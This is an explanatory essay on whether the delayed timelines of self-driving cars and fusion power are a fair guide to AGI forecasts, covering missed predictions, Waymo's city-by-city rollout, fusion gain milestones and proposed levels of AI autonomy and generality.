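# Disanalogies between AGI and self-driving cars or fusion as forecasting targets

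## What does it mean to judge AGI forecasts by self-driving cars and fusion?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, though forecasters define it in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work. The review reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate computing power. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047, while some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

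People who doubt early dates for AGI often point to self-driving cars and fusion power, where capable builders named a year and missed it. The usual reply is that AI differs from cars and reactors in ways that make its progress faster or steadier. Such a difference is a disanalogy, meaning that it weakens an inference from one case to the other. Doubters may be drawing different inferences from these cases, and whether the reply works depends on which one they mean.

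Engineers grade self-driving on the SAE levels, a six-step scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive anywhere a person could). A level 4 car also needs no human to take over, but only within a set area and in weather it can handle. The robotaxis of Waymo, Google's self-driving company, look like level 4 to an onlooker, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks rates them lower in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) because they call remote staff when they get stuck. He adds that nobody claims to have reached level 5.

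Fusion power would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Physicists track progress by scientific gain (Q), the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. Q above 1 is scientific breakeven, but a power plant needs a much higher Q. Suppose the heating system gets 40% of the electricity it draws into the fuel, and the turbines turn 40% of the resulting heat back into electricity. At Q = 1, such a plant recovers about a third of the electricity it uses. It needs a Q above 5 to generate as much electricity as it uses.

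### The argument from past delays

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The builders of self-driving cars and fusion reactors gave confident early dates.
2. The dates passed and the technology had not arrived.
3. The builders of AGI resemble them in whatever caused the error.
4. So a forecaster should push the AGI builders' dates back.

Missed dates are easy to document, at least for cars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, graded 31 self-driving forecasts and marked 27 as overoptimistic.

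It is less clear that "the builders" as a group were confident. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would reach ten US cities by July 2023, and he lost. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), Christiano recalls that almost everyone he consulted thought 50% was too high, and that the three people who worked on self-driving thought it was crazy. He attributes the impression of wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. Three insiders are a small sample, but his account fits the list of missed dates, which consists largely of public statements by executives. The argument can therefore fairly discount public dates from company leaders, since those are the ones that failed.

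The comparison rests mostly on a resemblance between the people building AGI and those building self-driving cars. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), Brooks wrote that the hubris about self-driving cars in 2018, when he made his first predictions about them, was at a similar level to the hubris about ChatGPT and AGI in 2023. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025) that the AI industry felt to him a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018.

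Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, looks at the record of one man who gave dates for both driverless cars and AGI. Musk spent a decade promising driverless cars. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he promised superhuman AI for everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus treats this as one forecast with the date moved. The targets differ slightly, since the newer one leaves out physical work, but Musk's habit of moving the date is still clear. His record is weak evidence about other forecasters.

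*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) gives examples of failed forecasts beyond self-driving cars. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to overtake radiologists by 2021, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected it to write 90% of code by September 2025. Bouchard concludes that forecasts of much greater abilities deserve doubt. But these forecasts failed in different ways. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei seems to have been wrong mainly about the timing.

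The best evidence that AGI forecasts differ from those for self-driving cars and fusion is the recent record of AI forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. The general public, AI researchers and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. Their record is much better than that of the car executives, but it covers only short forecasts. If longer ones also took up to three times as long as promised, AGI promised in three years could take nine.

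### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks has another argument, which doesn't rely on claims about anyone's judgement or motives. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then ran the start-up Aurora, had said that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks (2019) reasoned in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that an AGI with human abilities could surely drive, so if driverless cars take until somewhere between 2049 and 2069, AGI will take at least as long. He told a commenter that AGI is a strict superset of driving, so it cannot come sooner.

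If AGI includes driving, the first self-driving system cannot arrive later than the first AGI, but the two could arrive in the same week. If a laboratory built an AGI in 2032 that could drive, driving would be solved that year, that order would still hold, and Urmson would be wrong. Brooks's conclusion requires a reason to think that no route, including AGI, could solve driving sooner, and an expert on cars has no special knowledge of that.

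People disagree about whether AGI must be able to drive. Brooks told one reader that a system that cannot learn to drive should not be called AGI, but such a system might still qualify under a definition that covers only cognitive or digital work. People also disagree about whether driving or AGI is harder. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call self-driving "child's play" compared with AGI and point out that people have trained rats and goldfish to steer vehicles. Christiano thinks driving could be as hard as engineering or science, because evolution made people excellent at perceiving and reacting quickly. This is Moravec's paradox, the observation that what comes easily to humans is often hard for machines.

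Events have since favoured Christiano. By October 2026, as Todd recounts, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, while at the start of that year no company was claiming a level 5 car. Brooks can keep his inequality by insisting on a broad definition, but slow progress in driving doesn't show that progress in intellectual work must come later.

### The fusion version

The LessWrong post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* also argues that fusion will come before AGI. In its account, fusion scientists know the underlying physical laws, agree on a blueprint and have tens of billions of dollars to build it, while AGI has no agreed laws or blueprint and its largest projects cost tens of millions. Even so, the post gives fusion less than an even chance of reaching "positive energy" by 2035, the target of the international reactor project ITER.

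Commenters disputed nearly every part of this. One said ITER's budget should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on chips, not with the cost of training one model. That dispute is over, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, on Todd's figures. The same commenter denied any consensus that tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped reactors of ITER's type, would yield useful energy. The author replied that about 99% of people who had studied fusion thought Q above 1 possible. These were claims about different things, because a reactor can pass Q = 1 and still be useless as a power station.

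Another commenter cited the Breitspurbahn, the giant broad-gauge railway that Hitler planned for Europe. It was never built, though it needed no dramatic new technology, while smartphones became widespread without anyone planning them. This seems the most damaging reply. Knowing the physics of fusion lets people see how much work remains. Without equivalent knowledge for AGI, the amount of remaining work is uncertain, but that doesn't mean it will take longer.

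### Reference classes

These comparisons use a standard forecasting method based on a reference class, which is a set of past cases whose outcomes help to estimate a new one. The forecaster picks the set, looks at how often and by how much its members ran late, and adjusts the new date to match. Picking the set is hard because any case belongs to many. A robotaxi is an AI product, a safety-critical machine, a transport service that expands city by city, and something Elon Musk promised. Each of those classes has its own record of delay, and AGI belongs to only some of them.

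Past AI forecasts are also a reference class for AGI forecasts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about AI made before 2015. Experts contradicted each other, their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, and many put AI 15 to 25 years away. Someone who starts from this class will distrust AGI dates even without the comparison to self-driving cars, while someone who starts from Todd's 18 months will worry about being too slow.

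People also choose driving and fusion because both ran late, and a reference class made up of famous delays will always predict delay. A fair class would have to include cases like the board game Go, which one reader raised in reply to Brooks. In 2014, AI experts thought machine success at Go was at least ten years away, but a machine beat a leading professional in 2016.

### Capability and deployment

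A capability milestone is met when a system can do something, whether or not anyone uses it. A deployment milestone is met only when a system is in use at a stated scale. AGI, self-driving cars and fusion each have both kinds of milestone.

| | Capability milestone | Deployment milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving | A car completes trips in one city with nobody at the wheel | The public can hail such cars in ten US cities (the bet Christiano lost) |
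| Fusion | An experiment reaches a scientific gain above 1 | Power stations sell fusion electricity to the grid |
| AGI | A system does nearly all human cognitive work, at any cost | Such systems do most human work for under $25 an hour (the target Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose) |

Forecasts of when AGI will be invented can differ enormously from forecasts that also require it to be affordable and widely used. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten conditional probabilities to reach 0.4% for AGI by 2043. They give 60% to the first, that someone invents the algorithms. Most of the others concern conditions such as cheap computing, robots, chip factories, regulation and war. A brilliant AGI that costs too much to run would not count. Their 2023 essay's view of AI is dated, but the drop from 60% to 0.4% still shows how much a forecast depends on whether it includes these other conditions.

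Survey answers show a similar spread. Sarma and colleagues compare the median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task with 2116 for full automation of labour. They interpret the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some of the 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions, since they say framing alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

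A forecast of when a laboratory will first build AGI should be compared with the arrival of robotaxis in the first city, which for Christiano's bet was Phoenix in 2022. A common complaint is that optimists wrongly expected robotaxis in ten cities by 2023, so a laboratory head who expects AGI in 2028 is wrong too. This compares a deployment date for cars with a capability date for AGI. Expanding to ten cities required fleets, permits and customers, and Christiano thinks the pandemic set ride-hailing back badly. A laboratory head's prediction of a working system in the company's own data centre doesn't depend on any of that. The technology still explains some of the robotaxi delay, since Christiano also says that better technology would have brought faster deployment.

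Brooks's lower bound has the same flaw. A reader of his post found a fuller version of Urmson's forecast, which had small deployments within five years and then a phase-in over 30 to 50. Brooks replied, fairly, that the small deployments would not be level 5. But the 30 to 50 years describe how slowly a new kind of car spreads through traffic, so they give no lower bound on when a machine first learns to drive. Brooks separates the two in his own predictions. For a robot that can get around an ordinary American home, his earliest dates are 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one.

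### Which differences count

A disanalogy weakens the argument from past delays only if AI has a feature that the older technology lacked when its builders made their forecasts, and that feature makes AGI arrive earlier or makes its arrival date easier to predict.

Having no wheels is a feature that AI has and the cars of 2016 lacked, so it satisfies two parts of the test. It fails the last part because wheels did not cause anyone to miss a date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders blame the delays on rare situations on the road and on how slow and costly it is to learn from real driving, and a vehicle without wheels would have faced both problems. Fusion reactors have no wheels either, and they were also late. Most of the differences one could list between a car and a language model are likewise real but have no bearing on dates.

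People more easily forget to ask what advantages the older technology seemed to have at the time. Self-driving cars, for example, seemed to have abundant data, which sounds like an advantage peculiar to modern AI. In 2019 another of Brooks's readers pointed to Tesla's 500,000 data-gathering cars and quoted Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who believed that their data should cover every possible case. The predicted dates for self-driving cars still slipped.

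The differences can also be reasons to trust AGI forecasts less. Fusion researchers knew the physics and could calculate what a reactor had to achieve, while AGI researchers have no equivalent theory. If this makes AGI arrive later or its arrival harder to predict, then fusion's record understates how wrong AGI forecasts are likely to be.

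## What was forecast for self-driving cars and fusion, and what happened?

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, usually gave a year when he promised driverless cars, so his forecasts can be checked. From 2015 to 2019, he kept predicting them within one or two years. In May 2019 Brooks quoted a list of these predictions from the online magazine *The Ringer*. In 2015 Musk predicted that Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017 and regulators' approval a year later. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017. In 2017 he said people would be able to sleep safely in their Teslas in about two years. In April 2019 he told investors that by the next year a million Teslas would have self-driving hardware so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention".

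Brooks replied by predicting that on 31 December 2020 no Tesla taxis would be operating without a safety driver and carrying paying members of the public along ordinary streets to wherever they chose. Some people had taken Musk to mean that there would be a million. Brooks was right. Even Kai-Fu Lee, an investor whom Brooks describes as a very strong enthusiast for AI, had offered to eat the million taxis if they appeared. In February 2026 Tesla was still testing its robotaxis in only a few US cities, according to the Associated Press article *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026).

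Chris Urmson's record is more mixed. He once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. In 2018, when he was running Aurora, he said the company's partners wanted to launch in 2020 or 2021 with tens of thousands of vehicles. This was more the partners' wish than his own forecast, though he said Aurora was moving as quickly as it could to support it. In 2019 he forecast small deployments within five years, but in another interview that year he expected tens of thousands of vehicles in the same period.

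The small deployments came early. When Brooks wrote, every self-driving trial on public roads still had a person aboard for safety, and Waymo's Phoenix trial was limited to 400 approved riders. Seventeen months later, in October 2020, Waymo (2020) announced that it was opening a fully driverless service to the general public in Phoenix. The predicted tens of thousands of vehicles did not follow. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that a recall filed in 2026 by Waymo, the American market leader, covered 3,871 vehicles. Urmson was about right on when a service could start but far too optimistic about how fast the fleets would grow.

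### The bet on ten cities

Christiano's bet is a better test of forecasting than Musk's promises, because Christiano gave odds and wasn't selling cars. He put the chance of ten cities by July 2023 at 60% in April 2016, at 50–60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets, but they all depended on the same event, so losing them counts as one miss. Looking back in 2023, he thought 30–40% would have been reasonable, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%.

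Only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline. Waymo launched in San Francisco in 2024, then in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and in Miami in January 2026, according to EVMagz, a site about electric vehicles. On 24 February 2026 it launched in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. That brought its total to ten metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026).

Whether this settled the matter depends on what "available" means, since at first only people with an invitation could ride in the four new cities. Christiano's readers had already argued in 2023 over whether a service with a waiting list counts. Waymo dropped the invitations city by city, opening Miami and Orlando to everyone in April (*Florida’s New Way to Ride*, 2026). In its *From the road* (2026) notices, it announced the same for Nashville on 25 June, Dallas on 4 August, Houston on 20 August, and San Antonio,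 San Diego and Tampa on 14 October.

After losing, Christiano restated the target as ten of the fifty largest US cities. Orlando is too small for that list, so the tenth city for invited riders would be Nashville, where Waymo welcomed its first public riders in April (Waymo, 2026).

| Which cities count | Who can ride | Tenth city | Date | Months after July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any US city | Invited riders | One of the four that opened together | 24 February 2026 | 31 |
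| The 50 largest | Invited riders | Nashville | April 2026 | 33 |
| Any US city | Anyone | Houston | 20 August 2026 | 37 |
| The 50 largest | Anyone | San Antonio or San Diego | 14 October 2026 | 39 |

The dates for open service assume that anyone could already ride in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. August 2026 seems the fairest date for the tenth city, because the original bet set no minimum size and concerned a service available to the public. On that reading, the tenth city took ten and a half years from early 2016, about 40% longer than the roughly seven and a half Christiano had allowed. Musk's two-year promise of 2015 was still unmet after ten years.

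Christiano made a less noticed forecast in July 2023, when a reader asked whether he would take the same bet again with a deadline of July 2028. He said yes, and his median estimate for service reaching ten of the fifty largest cities was two and a half years, or about January 2026. He said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements. Service reached the tenth city in April or October 2026, depending on who must be able to ride, so he would have won the new bet with more than a year and a half to spare.

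Forecasting over a shorter period is easier, which explains some of the improvement. But the question had also changed. In 2016 nobody had a driverless service, so Christiano had to guess when the technology would be good enough. By 2023 it was good enough for a driverless service in Phoenix, so he had to guess how quickly a company could repeat what it had already done.

### What robotaxis can do now

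By September 2026 Waymo was carrying riders in 14 cities, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Figures compiled by the forecasting site FutureSearch show its reported traffic doubling from 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026. In February 2026 its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said Waymo was on track for a million a week by the end of the year. But the company has given no higher number since March, and in November it still reported more than half a million trips a week, so it seems about to miss its own target.

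Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state filings to count 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier. Growth within 2026 was much weaker, and the third quarter had 3% fewer rides than the second. Hubbard links the summer dip to Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways for more than two months.

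Freeway driving is the clearest remaining problem. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them the following May, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an imminent hazard and barred them starting 11 November. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on US 101, but it paused freeway rides in every city it serves.

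Weather also stops the cars. In May 2026 Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, and some of its cars had been driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). The company had already issued a recall over the problem. In the incident that prompted the recall, an empty car detected a flooded stretch of road that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*).

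People still help the cars. In California, Waymo's remote staff dealt with 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about four per hundred rides and one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. In 2019, Uber was far from meeting its target of having safety drivers step in only once every 13 miles. Advising a stationary car is less urgent than grabbing the wheel, so the gap between 13 and 200 miles probably understates the improvement.

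The cars appear to be safe within their limits. Waymo says its cars have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Hubbard finds 6.0 collisions per million miles in California, counting even the most minor contact. That is the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data.

All of this is level 4 at best. Two well-known programmers, John Carmack and Jeff Atwood, have a $10,000 charity bet on level 5. Atwood gives the terms in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. Carmack wins if, by 1 January 2030, passengers in major cities can use a car that performs every driving task in all conditions, apart from natural disasters and emergencies. A company that withdraws its cars from freeways because of roadworks, and from four cities because of a storm, is still some way from that standard with three years left.

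### Fusion's target dates

The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 set one of fusion's best-known official target dates, calling for a working demonstration power plant in the United States by about 2000. The goal failed partly because Congress never provided the money the act envisaged. Nobody has built such a plant since.

Scientists have, however, passed scientific breakeven. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 lasers at a tiny target that holds the fuel. Its managers missed their 2012 deadline for getting more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) dates the first success to 5 December 2022, with a gain (the ratio of energy out to energy in) of 1.5. By May 2024 the laboratory had announced four more successes, the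 best with a gain of about 2.4. In April 2025 it reached a gain of 4.13, and by then eight shots had exceeded 1.

This was about ten years late, and it is still a long way from a power station. The 2022 shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, while the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). The gain was 1.5, so about 2.1 megajoules reached the target, or 0.5% of the electricity. A power station that used the same lasers and turned 40% of its heat back into electricity would need a gain of about 500 just to run itself. More efficient lasers would greatly reduce that number, but a gain of 4.13 is still far too low.

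Progress with magnets looks slower still. The highest gain in a tokamak is still the one that the Joint European Torus in Britain reached in 1997, and it was below 1. The same machine reached 0.33 in 2021 and 0.37 in 2023. Its operators were preparing methods for ITER in those later experiments, not trying for a record gain, and they did set a record of 69 megajoules for the energy from a single experiment.

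Two machines could break it. One is SPARC, a compact tokamak with unusually strong magnets that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is finishing. In August 2026, Shankland (2026) wrote for the company in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that it would start operating SPARC "in coming months". Its operators will begin with low-power tests and work up to a gain above 1. The company designed the machine for a gain above 10, so SPARC could fall well short of its design and still pass 1.

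ITER is much further off. In 2024 its managers postponed the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel it needs for high gain, from 2035 to 2039. Alain Bécoulet, the project's chief scientist, told the *Financial Times* that he expects experimental reactors to produce substantial fusion power within the next decade, but only in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds, which are too short to sell to a grid.

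Helion, a start-up backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, gave much earlier dates. According to Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, the company first said that its prototype, Polaris, would show net electricity, meaning that it would generate more than it used, as soon as 2024. In 2026 Helion changed the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could meet while consuming far more than it produced. Helion justified the change by saying that the industry had never defined net electricity well. Neuhauser points out that the term is in common use and that every fusion developer is trying to achieve net electricity.

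Helion has also softened its promise of a commercial plant. As late as December 2025, it predicted on its website that the plant, Orion, would start producing electricity by 2028 and would produce at least 50 megawatts after a ramp-up period. In 2026 it removed the prediction about when electricity would start, and it now says only that Orion will "begin initial operations" in 2028, without defining them. Jackie Siebens, its public affairs director, told a conference that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028 under any circumstances. Full power will come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

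A delay of a year or two would be modest for fusion. The more serious doubt is whether Helion's design can work. The French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas argued in a 2026 paper that a reactor like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem wrong by orders of magnitude, though he admits he is pessimistic about fusion companies in general. Karl Lackner, a German physicist, doubts that the fuel's ions can stay much hotter than its electrons, as the design requires. Helion replies that its machine recovers electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates allow, and can do so before the ions cool. Polaris could settle the dispute by producing net electricity, but Helion has just dropped that goal.

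### Whose dates were wrong

Musk and Helion were both late, and both were far more optimistic in public than most people who knew the field. The self-driving engineers who called Christiano's odds crazy did so while Musk was promising that within about a year a car would be able to drive itself across the country. Almost every fusion developer other than Helion was aiming for the 2030s at the earliest. Musk and Helion both had a reason to name early dates, because investors want to know when they will see revenue. Neuhauser credits Helion's bold claims with helping it raise $1.5 billion.

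Insiders as well as salesmen made forecasts that were too optimistic. Urmson, as much an insider as anyone, expected large fleets years before they could exist. In fusion, a national legislature and a government laboratory also set dates that were missed. Neither was selling shares, but both had programmes to fund or defend, which may have influenced their forecasts in a similar way.

Sceptics also made mistakes. Brooks was right about Tesla, and right to dismiss forecasts of tens of thousands of driverless vehicles by 2021. But he also told a reader in 2019 that capable self-driving cars would probably need many changes to roads, and communication between vehicles. Waymo has since spread to 14 cities on existing streets. Someone who relied on Brooks would have judged the early dates well but been surprised by how the technology spread.

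### Late by years or by decades

The forecasting record for self-driving cars depends heavily on which forecast one picks, but the wait for them got shorter over time. Waymo operated in one city in 2020, added a second in 2024 and was in ten by February 2026. Once the cars worked in a few places, the company could repeat the process, and outsiders could forecast its expansion to within a year.

Since 1980, the expected wait for a first fusion plant has fallen by less than ten years. Congress then wanted a demonstration plant in about 20 years. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is now confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s, more than ten years from now. He thinks early plants will need about ten years of testing, so he expects a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. Engineers still have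 to find materials that survive inside a reactor, and to breed tritium outside a laboratory.

The two cases therefore support different doubts about AGI. If AGI resembles self-driving cars, we should expect it to arrive some years later than its builders promise and to spread unevenly once it works. The comparison with fusion gives reason to doubt that anyone can yet say when AGI will arrive, because a field can meet its scientific goal and still be decades from a useful machine.

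## Does AGI arrive by degrees while self-driving and fusion had to cross a line?

People who expect AGI soon sometimes argue that progress toward it is gradual, visible to outsiders, and useful at every stage, so nothing depends on a final step. An AI that can only draft emails is already worth having, one that can also write software is worth more, and so on up to AGI. By contrast, a robotaxi that still needs a driver does the same job as an ordinary taxi at a higher cost, and a fusion reactor that uses more electricity than it makes is no use as a power station.

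Self-driving cars and fusion also progressed in visible steps. If AI differs from them here, it must be because its early steps are more useful.

### The steps in driving

The SAE levels, which the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014, divide the work between car and person:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
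| 1 | Steers or controls its speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly and corrects mistakes |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions, and stops safely if it cannot continue | Nothing, within those conditions |
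| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

Engineers call the "certain conditions" the operational design domain: the places, speeds and weather that the system can handle.

Self-driving had a public scale of progress before Musk made the promises he failed to keep. The lower levels were useful too, since drivers were already paying for level 1 systems, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front.

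The scale didn't help much with dates, partly because the level number leaves out the size of the domain. A shuttle that runs along one street and a taxi service that covers a whole city can both be level 4. On the usual grading, Waymo was at level 4 when it served only Phoenix, and it is still at level 4 now that it serves 14 cities. The domain can also shrink, as it did when Waymo took its cars off freeways.

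Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022, didn't think self-driving was solved even though Waymo was already carrying passengers in several cities, as Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025) reported. He explained in an October 2025 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that by self-driving he usually means self-driving at scale, where people no longer have to get a driving licence. Someone in Phoenix who takes a robotaxi to work could reasonably reply that self-driving arrived years ago. Driving became automated in some places and conditions, then in more of them, and no single day marks its arrival.

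The value of self-driving still jumps, at least for a taxi company, once no driver has to be in the car. At level 2, somebody has to watch the road for the whole journey, so the company pays for as many hours of a driver's time as before, plus the equipment. Without a driver in the car, it saves nearly all of those hours. Waymo's remote staff still help cars that get stuck, but so rarely that one person can presumably look after many cars. The jump is smaller for private owners, many of whom will pay for a car that only makes a long drive less tiring.

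### The steps in fusion

Fusion has a longer ladder, and physicists use the word "gain" for several of its rungs. In each case they divide the energy that comes out by the energy that goes in, but they count more and more of what goes in:

- **Fuel gain** counts only the energy inside the hottest part of the fuel. The OMEGA laser in Rochester, New York, passed 1 on this measure in results published in 2024, according to Wurzel and Hsu. Its scientific gain was 0.02.
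- **Scientific gain**, the usual measure, counts the energy delivered to the fuel.
- **Wall-plug gain** counts the electricity that the lasers or heating system draw. NIF's shot of December 2022, with a scientific gain of 1.5, managed about 0.007.
- **Plant-level gain** compares the electricity a whole power station generates with the electricity it uses. Above 1, the station has some to sell.

Affordable power comes after all of these.

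Physicists have disagreed about when NIF reached ignition. In August 2021, a shot there heated the fuel enough for the burn to start spreading by itself, which counts as ignition on one definition. The US National Academies' definition required more fusion energy than the lasers had put in, and NIF achieved that 16 months later.

The jump in value comes at plant level. Take the example power station again, with its 40% efficient heating and turbines. For every 100 units of electricity that it uses, it does this:

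| Scientific gain | Electricity generated | Left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | None |
| 5 | 96 | None |
| 10 | 176 | 76 |
| 20 | 336 | 236 |
| 30 | 496 | 396 |

Raising a fusion station's gain from 1 to 5 would be a major achievement for physicists, but the station would still have no electricity to sell. Raising it from 10 to 20 would triple the station's sales. So fusion does have a line to cross, but a station just past it would sell too little electricity to ever repay the cost of building it. How far past the line a station must go depends on what it cost to build and how many hours a year it can run.

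The claimed difference therefore applies much more to fusion than to self-driving cars. A fusion plant has no electricity to sell until it generates more than it uses, whereas drivers have paid for partial automation for years.

### The assistant and the worker

AI may have a similar line, at the point where nobody has to check its work. In October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had just accepted that this was the year of AI agents when he heard Karpathy argue that they would take more like a decade. Willison realised that they meant different things by "agent". Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern you would hire, and for him the agents programmers were already using, such as Claude and Codex, did not meet that standard.

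Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report, but only two to check and correct an AI's draft. The AI makes the analyst five times as productive, but faster or cheaper drafts would add little more, because the two hours of checking remain. If the drafts become good enough to send out unread, the analyst's employer can order a thousand overnight without hiring anyone. A taxi company gets the same jump at level 4, because it too no longer pays for a person's time on each job.

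However, the AI was already saving time before the jump, unlike a level 2 car. Supervising a car takes as long as driving it, but checking a draft usually takes less time than writing one, so AI can save labour while it still makes mistakes. This seems to be an advantage over self-driving, but its size depends on the task. An editor can quickly check whether a summary reads well, while a lawyer checking that a brief overlooks no precedent may need almost as long as writing it would take, in which case the AI saves little time.

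People will also stop checking an AI's work sooner where mistakes do less harm, so the line falls in a different place for each kind of work. A company might let an AI answer routine customer questions alone while a lawyer still reads every contract it drafts. The AI would then have something like an operational design domain, defined by kinds of task instead of streets and weather. If that domain widens as Waymo's has, unsupervised work will start well before AGI and keep spreading afterwards, with setbacks along the way.

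Whether AI works alone is a poor indicator of how close AGI is, because companies decide how much to supervise it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels of autonomy, which differ in how involved the user is. It gives an example of an agent that its developer can set to any of these levels without changing its model, tools or surroundings. An incautious company could therefore give full autonomy to an unreliable agent.

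### Google DeepMind's levels

AI researchers have borrowed the idea of levels from driving. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, cite the SAE levels as their precedent for grading AI at Google DeepMind. They rate each system by how well it performs and by whether its abilities are narrow or general. A general system needs to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and they grade it as follows:

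| Level | Performance on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging AGI | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent AGI | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3, Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superintelligence | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" puts ChatGPT and its rivals, as of September 2023, at level 1 of its scale for general AI. A car that could drive anywhere would not be on that scale, because the paper would class it as narrow AI however well it drove.

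Someone could announce the arrival of AGI at at least two points on this scale. Morris and colleagues think level 2, which matches the median professional, fits most earlier ideas of AGI. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Morris and colleagues match that definition to level 4, the top 1% of professionals. Getting from level 2 to level 4 could take months or many years.

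They also don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, saying only that the share will be very high and probably not 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a related criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who propose five levels of generality because the scheme grades performance in steps but allows only two values for breadth, narrow and general. Without levels like these, a system has to cross an undefined threshold to count as general at all.

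In DeepMind's later proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about drawing a line. They suggest testing a system on ten mental faculties, such as perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and plotting where it ranks on each among a broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education. In their view, a system that beats the median on all ten probably does well in many real situations. But they would want to scrutinize even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten further before drawing conclusions. They also say that several faculties, including learning and attention, still lack good tests.

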